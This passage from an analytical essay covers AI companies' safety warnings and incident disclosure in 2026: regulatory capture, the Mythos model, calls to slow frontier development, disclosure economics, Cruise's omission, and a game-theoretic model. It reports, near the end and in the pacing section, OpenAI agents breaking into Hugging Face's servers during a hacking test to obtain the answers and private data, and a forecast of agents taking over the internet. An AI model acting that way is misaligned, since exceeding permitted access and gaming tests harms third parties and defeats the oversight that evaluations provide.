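In the fight for control of OpenAI, Altman's opponents accused him of telling people too little about safety. But when an AI company publicises a danger in its own product, critics may accuse it of boasting or of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. Drug makers rarely face this suspicion. When Merck announced that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, nobody thought it was advertising the drug, since that risk was of no use to patients. A model that can break into a bank's computers, however, is probably good at ordinary programming as well, so customers also learn from the warning how capable it is.

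A company's safety warning can both attract customers who want the most powerful model and build support for a law that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### Rules that cost competitors more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how a company can profit from making its industry more expensive to operate in. It compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. The large company loses more than its victims because it sells more, and it may never earn the money back. Raising competitors' costs can pay off immediately, even if none of them closes, because they produce less and the large company can then raise its prices or sell more. For instance, a mandatory product standard might exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant company.

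One example is an industry-wide wage agreement in American mining. The dominant companies used more machinery and less labour, so higher wages hurt their small competitors more.

Suppose a new AI law requires audits and reports that cost every company $20 million a year, whatever its size:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $10 million |
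| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.2% | 40% |
| Profit after the law | $1.98 billion | −$10 million |

The law barely affects the large company, while the small one starts losing money. If ten such small companies close, and the large company picks up $100 million of their sales and keeps half as profit, it gains $50 million from a law that costs it $20 million. But if the law exempts companies with sales below $100 million, none of them close and the large company is $20 million worse off.

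Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A fixed cost such as an annual audit doesn't make an extra customer more expensive to serve, so a small company that survives has little reason to raise its prices. The large company therefore gains mainly if the cost drives competitors out or stops new ones from starting.

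The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) of where a law like this gets the public support it needs. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, he had been surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists' respectable argument helps both groups get the law they want.

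Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory can explain why a rule passes, but it can't show whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it. The roles of bootlegger and Baptist are also hard to separate inside an AI company, where the chief executive may both sincerely fear the technology and own a lot of stock.

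### GPT-2 and the first dispute with Sacks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying people might use it for things like fake news. Some researchers accused the company of hype. Two computer science graduates published their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did OpenAI little harm, since GPT-2 was not a product, and brought it a lot of attention. Still, nobody could have been sure in February that the model was harmless. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then a senior research leader at OpenAI.

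The accusation that safety warnings are a way to shape regulation became prominent in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they govern. Sacks said the state laws Anthropic encouraged were damaging startups.

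Amodei answered that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law Anthropic had supported spared smaller companies. Most of that law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good reply to the accusation that Anthropic wanted to crush startups with paperwork, because the exemption removes most of what Anthropic could gain that way.

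### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its reason was that other developers would soon have similar models, and defenders needed time to repair their software first.

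Altman called this "fear-based marketing" in an interview with the podcast *Core Memory*. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts the remark, then presents a mathematical model of how competitors respond to such warnings.

Anthropic certainly did some marketing. Ding notes that it published the model's benchmark results alongside the warning, though software makers didn't need them to fix their code. The organisations in Glasswing were also the kind of large customers any AI company wants. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, which was generous but also resembled a free trial.

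It would have been hard to warn so many organisations in secret, though, and smaller ones outside the programme needed to know to update their software quickly. Anthropic reported the details of unfixed flaws privately to the software's makers, so the announcement did not give attackers a list of them. Without the benchmark results, outsiders would have had even less evidence for judging whether the danger was real.

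*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better it was at finding flaws in practice.

Other tests are consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But the network had no active defenders, so the test could not show how Mythos would do against a well-guarded company. AISLE, a security company, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models recognised many of the flaws. Finding a flaw this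 way is easier than searching a whole program for it, and AISLE sells a competing service, but the result still makes Mythos's discoveries look less exceptional.

The evidence supports the decision to restrict Mythos better than it supports the most impressive part of the publicity, the number of flaws found. That number depends heavily on how long a company pays to run its model. The ability to build attacks is more relevant to whether the public should have the model, and Mythos made a real jump in that ability. The earlier trend suggested that other models would reach the same level around November, so defenders had a short but useful head start.

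OpenAI's conduct also makes Altman's remark hard to take at face value. Since February it had run a programme that gave vetted users greater access to its models for security work, and it expanded the programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement. In August it gave a similar warning about its own model, Astra. Altman may have been right that Anthropic profited from the fear, but OpenAI evidently thought the fear had some basis.

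### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that this was necessary because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

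That forecast goes far beyond what happened at Hugging Face, where, as Amodei acknowledged, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He did not use the incident to recommend Claude over ChatGPT, whereas a company that wanted only a competitive gain would have insisted that the problem was OpenAI's alone.

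The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries, above all China. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that competitors responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

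The agreement among competitors is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Salop and Scheffman showed that when newcomers find it hard to enter an industry, a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits. A joint slowdown could also save the leading companies a lot of money on training while leaving them in the same order. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing not to compete. But someone who sincerely feared a race would also ask for a joint slowdown.

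The companies had political reasons too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggested that backing limits might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as Senator Sanders's proposed ban. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also noted that the companies and their investors stood to make money from stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Those earlier calls make it less likely that it invented the warning for its listing, but they could also have been part of a long effort at regulatory capture.

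On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) lists the law's main parts in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Companies could not go ahead with models whose safeguards had not kept pace with their abilities.

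*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other companies called for limits the same day, but not all of them endorsed this plan. Altman and Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

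### Would the law shut out startups?

Sacks also called the November plan regulatory capture. He argued that it would impose fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" and that it could not work for the many small, custom models that businesses now use. This is the same argument as in the $20 million example, and whether it applies depends on which companies the law covers.

Sacks had better grounds for this complaint in October, when an earlier bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

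A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a model announced in 2022, and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

Many startups can raise $14 million, and the price falls as chips improve. A company on that budget would struggle to pay another $20 million a year for audits.

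The November outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which is close to what Sacks had said might be reasonable. If Congress wrote the law that way, most of the custom models he mentioned would be exempt. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay, but if it was already spending $1 billion on training, $20 million would add only 2%. However, Congress might broaden a bill that starts with a narrow definition. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Extending the law to those models would revive Sacks's objection.

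Sacks has interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist, so rules that burden startups could cost him and his investors money, and he co-chairs a council that advises Trump, who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also dissented from the September call. In a follow-up post, Parekh says Huang and Amodei opposed each other all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train models on, and it would lose sales if they trained less or if the US tightened its limits on exports to China, as Amodei wants. These interests don't make the argument about fixed costs wrong.

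Some critics wanted regulation but distrusted the companies proposing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wrote that Trump was foolish to reject new rules but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

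The October bill partly supports Shoker's objection. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's 2025 law uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic did not invent them. But such a rule would probably do little about harms to one person at a time, such as the suicides that families have blamed on chatbots.

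### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

Nobody can observe Amodei's motives directly, but his company's behaviour provides some evidence of them. A warning is more believable if the company loses something by issuing it, if outsiders can check it, and if the company supports rules that would restrict it more than its competitors.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales by holding back Mythos, from April until it released a safeguarded model of the same class in June. Outsiders cannot tell how much revenue that was. A model of this size is expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. The publicity was also riskier than an ordinary advertisement, because Anthropic's claims about hacking helped make the company a target for the government's withdrawal order that June.

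The sacrifices in November were easier to see. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

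But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A single day's movement is weak evidence, especially for a company that had only just listed. Investors may have been relieved about security, or expected the proposed law to favour Anthropic. Either way, they did not treat the delay as a serious loss, which makes it hard to present the delay as a sacrifice of market value.

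Anthropic also set itself a weaker rule than the one it wants in law. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, while Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90. He calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. There is a reason for the difference, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. But in February the same reasoning led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and people who remember that will want a firmer commitment.

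OpenAI made sacrifices too. It had paused training of its most advanced models by late September, and Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already complained that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay going public.

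Anthropic's claims about Mythos have fairly good outside support, because a government institute tested it and the results supported part of them. The forecast about agents taking over the internet is much harder to test, because outside evaluators can establish what today's agents do but not what more capable ones will do in a year. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, which Amodei compared to bank supervision. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November outline would partly address this objection by letting testers block a model, but until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators depend on Anthropic's cooperation.

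The proposed waiting period is the best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, the leader has to stop while companies behind it can keep catching up. But if every company near the frontier has to wait each time, the rule could protect Anthropic's lead. Congress would have to settle this in the wording, and Anthropic's position on it would help show whether the charge is fair.

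Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This would expose Anthropic to stricter state laws, which a company seeking easy rules would normally oppose. But complying with many different state laws takes lawyers, and large companies can afford more of them.

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think it has done too little about safety. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes much further than a 14-day wait.

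Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei has said he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A long extension while OpenAI and Google kept training would be hard to explain as marketing.

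## What a company gains and loses by disclosing

When Anthropic warned about its Mythos model, critics described the warning as marketing. A company that expects that response has a reason to keep the next hazard it finds to itself. A company that has had an accident has even more to fear from competitors, legislators and lawyers. But silence is also risky, because someone else may reveal the problem, and people will then ask why the company didn't.

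### A simple rule

If a company thinks only about money, disclosing pays when:

D < p × E

D is what the company loses by announcing the problem itself, minus any credit it gets for candour. The chance that others reveal the problem if the company stays silent is p, and E is what the company loses if they do.

Suppose D is $40 million and E is $100 million. With a 30% chance of exposure, silence costs an average of $30 million, so it is cheaper than disclosing. With a 50% chance it costs $50 million, and disclosing is cheaper. The costs are equal when p is D ÷ E, or 40%. Other people's behaviour can move this threshold a long way:

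| | D ($ million) | E ($ million) | Disclosing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Competitors attack companies that confess | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Competitors attack however the news comes out | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| The law punishes concealment | 40 | 200 | 20% |

Attacks by competitors discourage disclosure most when they target only companies that volunteer bad news. Outside investigators, such as journalists and safety researchers, raise p without changing the threshold. If they raise p from 30% to 50%, the company in the starting case should disclose.

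The chance of exposure also grows with time. If it is 10% a year, it reaches 41% over five years, just enough to make disclosing the better choice in the starting case. But a chief executive who plans to leave in two years has only a 19% chance of still being in the job when the problem is exposed, and may prefer to leave it to a successor.

Cyber-attacks provide some evidence on D and E. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise their study of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.72% over the next month when it disclosed an attack immediately, and by 3.56% when it kept quiet and outsiders discovered the attack.

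Companies had hidden the more severe attacks, so part of the larger fall would have happened even if they had disclosed them. Using these figures as D and E therefore gives too low a threshold, with disclosing the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 20%. If announcing those same attacks would have caused a 2% fall, the threshold would be 56%.

The companies that hid attacks tended to have fewer financial analysts following them, which fits the rule, since analysts make discovery more likely. These companies also faced less risk of lawsuits. But according to the same research, disclosing an attack almost automatically leads to a lawsuit, so the threat of being sued can raise both D and E.

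### Why silence should look suspicious

A company can lose by staying silent even if nobody exposes the problem, because customers and investors may notice the silence and draw their own conclusions. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, because the buyer can count them later. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six.

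In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about salesmen. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling, because staying silent becomes worse than disclosing for one group after another. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 tell employers their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the students with the lowest possible grade have nothing to gain by disclosing.

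Plenty of companies publish little about safety and keep their customers. If unravelling worked for AI companies, customers would treat a company that published no safety results as the most dangerous one on the market, and there would be little need for disclosure laws. Unravelling requires that disclosure puts little burden on the company, that outsiders can check what is disclosed, and that they know when a company is withholding something. The last condition is the hardest to meet for safety incidents.

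### When nobody knows what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that affects the share price but is of no use to competitors. He answered that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose a product is worth $100 million if a safety test goes well and $60 million if the test finds a hazard. Both results are equally likely, so an untested product is worth $80 million on average. Of 100 companies with such a product, 50 have tested it. The 25 with good results publish them. The other 75 say nothing, and investors value them all at the average:

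(50 × 80 + 25 × 60) ÷ 75 ≈ $73 million

Investors therefore value a company that hides a hazard at $73 million instead of $60 million. This comes at the expense of the untested companies, which investors value at $73 million instead of $80 million. If 95 of the 100 companies had tested their products, investors would value a silent company at only about $62 million, so hiding a hazard would gain it very little. A legal duty to test would therefore put pressure on companies to publish, even if the law did not require publication, as long as investors knew about the duty.

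Incidents are even easier to hide than test results. A company whose AI agents have never misbehaved has nothing to publish that would prove it, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that is keeping an incident secret.

### When disclosure helps a competitor

A company can also stay silent when everyone knows it has information. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modeled disclosure as having a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee or the harm from telling competitors something useful. In 1990 Alfred Wagenhofer replaced the fixed cost with a competitor that sees what the company discloses and then decides whether to act against it.

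*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) compares the two models using companies whose values are spread evenly over a range, say from zero to $100 million. In Verrecchia's model, if disclosing costs $10 million, only companies worth more than $20 million disclose. The silent ones are worth $10 million on average, so a company worth exactly $20 million ends up with $10 million whether or not it discloses. If disclosing costs $50 million or more, no company discloses.

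Wagenhofer's model can produce a stranger pattern. Suppose a competitor attacks any company it believes is worth at least $70 million, and the attack costs that company $50 million. One stable outcome is that companies worth less than $40 million stay silent, and so do those worth between $70 million and $90 million. The silent companies are then worth $40 million on average, which is too little to provoke an attack:

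| True value ($ million) | Value if it discloses | Value if it is silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | Silence |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | Disclosure |
| 80 | 30 (after an attack) | 40 | Silence |
| 95 | 45 (after an attack) | 40 | Disclosure |

The company worth $80 million hides good news to avoid attracting the competitor, and the company worth $20 million benefits because outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Full disclosure is also always a possible outcome in Wagenhofer's model, since every company will disclose if outsiders assume the worst about companies that don't. But Suijs shows that any fixed cost of disclosure, however small, rules out full disclosure.

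These models help explain why managers stay silent, but Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models predict. The models usually assume that managers care only about today's share price, whereas managers may also want a reputation for honesty or fear a lawsuit if they wait.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise shows how high E can be. In October 2023, one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her.

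The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company told the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees summarised the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and left the dragging out again. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report. A second report, ten days after the accident, did not mention the dragging either.

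Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded, according to Cruise's summary, that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings. The programmer Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report describe a plan to let the video "speak for itself", but internet trouble interrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were due to brief regulators.

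Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their taxi had caused the accident. The reports were wrong, because a human-driven car had hit the pedestrian first. But the leaders were so focused on correcting them that they left out the part of the accident for which Cruise deserved blame.

Cruise's own law firm was not a neutral judge, although it harshly criticized the company for "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024). Its finding about intent covered only the spoken briefings. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false written record with intent to influence the investigation.

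The direct penalties were small. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*). The larger losses came from the suspension of Cruise's California permits. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and lost most of its senior management. In December 2024 General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, ended the robotaxi business.

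Only some of this belongs in E. General Motors said it was ending the business because expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. California had also called the cars a danger to the public, and it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. Still, IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Quinn Emanuel attributed the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff.

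Cruise's omission made no sense under the simple rule. The chance of exposure was close to 100%, because Cruise had given NHTSA the video. Even a very damaging announcement would have been better than letting officials discover the dragging and wonder why nobody had mentioned it. But the rule assumes that a company decides like one well-informed person, and at Cruise the people who knew the most were not always the ones talking to the regulator.

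Cruise later published the findings of its investigation, shared some privileged documents and made witnesses available, and prosecutors gave it credit for doing so. A company that has concealed something can therefore still reduce its losses by being candid later.

### Do heavier penalties produce more disclosure?

Harsher penalties for concealment are the obvious way to prevent another case like Cruise's. They raise E, which usually makes disclosure more attractive to a single company, but the effect is less certain once investors and customers adjust to the penalties.

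Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled companies that may face costly lawsuits if they hide bad news. If all of them always announced it, investors would take silence as proof that nothing was wrong. A company with bad news would then be tempted to stay silent to get a higher share price. In the model, companies therefore disclose bad news only some of the time.

The model also includes whistle-blowers, who earn a reward for exposing concealment but must spend effort looking for it. Under the US False Claims Act, for example, a whistle-blower can receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered in a case that the government joins. If penalties were so heavy that nobody concealed anything, whistle-blowers would find nothing and stop looking, and concealment would become safe again. In the model, some concealment therefore remains however large the penalty.

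*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that the seller withheld bad news. In the model, increasing the compensation leads to less disclosure over a wide range of conditions. Buyers who expect compensation are willing to pay more when the seller is silent, and the higher price makes silence more attractive.

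This result holds only if the expected compensation is less than the amount the buyer overpaid. If the seller has a 25% chance of being caught, the compensation would have to be more than four times the overpayment to outweigh the gain from hiding bad news. Fines like Cruise's don't have the same side effect, because the money goes to the government, so customers have no reason to pay more.

### Ding's two laboratories

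For a hazard finding, the main danger of disclosure may be that a competitor learns how advanced the company is. Ding built a model of this problem in November 2026, using Anthropic's warning about Mythos as the motivating example. It has two AI laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A has just tested a model, and it privately knows:

- whether the tests produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability
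- whether it has reached a technical milestone, which makes it "advanced" but still leaves B a chance to catch up
- how much a warning would cost to prepare, including independent checks and the removal of details that attackers could use

If A has evidence of a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot invent a danger, because the evidence has to be verifiable. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. B sees only whether A has issued a warning, and then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up its research.

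B can learn something about A's progress from the warning, even though the warning doesn't mention it, because advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangers. In Ding's worked example, 20% of projects produce a hazard finding. A is advanced in 70% of the cases with a finding and 10% of the cases without one.

A's payoff from issuing a warning, compared with staying silent, is:

b − k − (x × K)

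Here b is what A gains by reporting. It includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories, plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The cost of preparing the warning is k, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12. The chance that B speeds up after a warning is x, and K is what A loses if B does. K is 3 if A is an advanced laboratory, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and 1 if A is less advanced.

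B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. Speeding up costs B 3, plus another 3 if a warning has confirmed the danger, since rushing then carries more risk. After a warning, B's expected payoff is therefore:

10 × (chance that A is advanced) − 6

B expects to gain from speeding up only if it thinks the chance is above 60%. Without a warning, it expects to lose 1.4, so it keeps to its plan.

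### Why the leader stays silent more often

Suppose the return to reporting is 4. If B never reacted to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would report equally often, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones. B would then want to speed up after every warning. But if B always did so, many advanced laboratories would stop reporting. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings would fall to about 44%, and B would no longer gain by speeding up.

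The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes, with B speeding up after 61% of warnings. At that rate, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so B is indifferent between speeding up and waiting. An advanced laboratory reports if preparing the warning costs less than about 2.2, and a less advanced one reports if it costs less than about 3.4. If two laboratories had the same evidence of a danger and the same cost of 3, the less advanced one would therefore report it, while the advanced one would stay silent because it has more to lose.

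Ding then raises the return to 7 by increasing the outside reward, and separately adds a confidential channel at a return of 4:

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard finding | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that make B speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
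| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

With the higher reward, more laboratories report their findings, but B speeds up after every public warning, so accidents become more likely. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but B raises that chance by 4 points if it speeds up. A warning therefore reduces the overall risk only if B speeds up less than 75% of the time. The changes in the table are much smaller than these because they are averages over all projects, most of which have no hazard to report.

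Someone who checked only the published warnings would miss this, because the change is in B's response. At a return of 7, more warnings are published, all of them are still true, and the proportion from advanced laboratories is almost unchanged, at 61% instead of 60%.

A moderate reward is still useful. Without one, the return to reporting would be just 0.75, which is A's own benefit from a lower accident risk, and few laboratories would report. The accident risk is lowest when the return is about 2.5. Above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good.

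In this model, A's voluntary warnings always reduce the accident risk if A receives no outside reward for them. Preparing a warning uses resources and may shrink A's lead, so A will issue one only if the danger to itself falls enough to make up for both. If warnings also bring good publicity, a lower accident risk is no longer guaranteed, because A might issue one for the attention even if B's response made an accident more likely. Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" would therefore matter for safety even if every statement in a warning were true.

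### What the confidential channel changes

A confidential reporting channel lets A tell defenders about a danger without B finding out. Ding assumes that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With the same outside reward, A's return is 3.75 from a confidential report and 4 from a public warning.

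An advanced laboratory therefore gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially. It would lose 3 if B sped up after a public warning, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of that is above about 8% (0.25 ÷ 3). If B sped up more often than this, public warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to speed up. So B speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings.

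About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the others still warn the public. Because B is now much less likely to respond, both advanced and less advanced laboratories report more of their hazard findings. Accident risk falls more than six times as much as it does with public warnings alone.

This depends on the channel staying secret. Real confidential channels can leak, and B might also learn of the danger from one of the defenders. If B expected leaks, a confidential report would protect A's lead less well, and some advanced laboratories would go back to not disclosing the danger.

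### How far to trust the model

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, not to estimate how real companies behave, and the results are sensitive to them. B speeds up only because 70% of hazard findings come from advanced laboratories, which is above the 60% threshold for speeding up to be worthwhile. At 60% or lower, no warning would make B speed up, so the confidential channel would have no speed-up to prevent. If the lead were too large for B to close, a warning might even make B slow down.

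The model also covers hazard findings, not accidents. An accident often has victims, who may reveal it even if the company stays silent, and who may win damages. Ding includes neither exposure by outsiders nor penalties for silence, so p is effectively zero. Competitors may also learn little about a company's progress from news of an accident. The news that a Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian gave Cruise's competitors no reason to speed up their research.

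There is some evidence that AI companies react to news of one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but those rumours were about mathematics rather than a safety warning. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published the model's benchmark results at the same time, so competitors did not have to infer its abilities from the warning.

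The model's main prediction is that the leader stays silent more often. To test this, researchers would need to know which warnings companies decided not to publish. Ding suggests requiring companies to log their safety tests confidentially with an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could compare the logs with the public warnings. If the model is right, the unpublished findings should come disproportionately from the most advanced projects.

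## What AI companies disclosed in 2026, and what followed

Ding's model covers dangers that only the company knows about. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents got into other organisations' computers and websites, where outsiders could find traces. Over the next three months, OpenAI and others disclosed incidents, some on their own initiative and some because outsiders had found them first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

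On 16 July Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, the agents had searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

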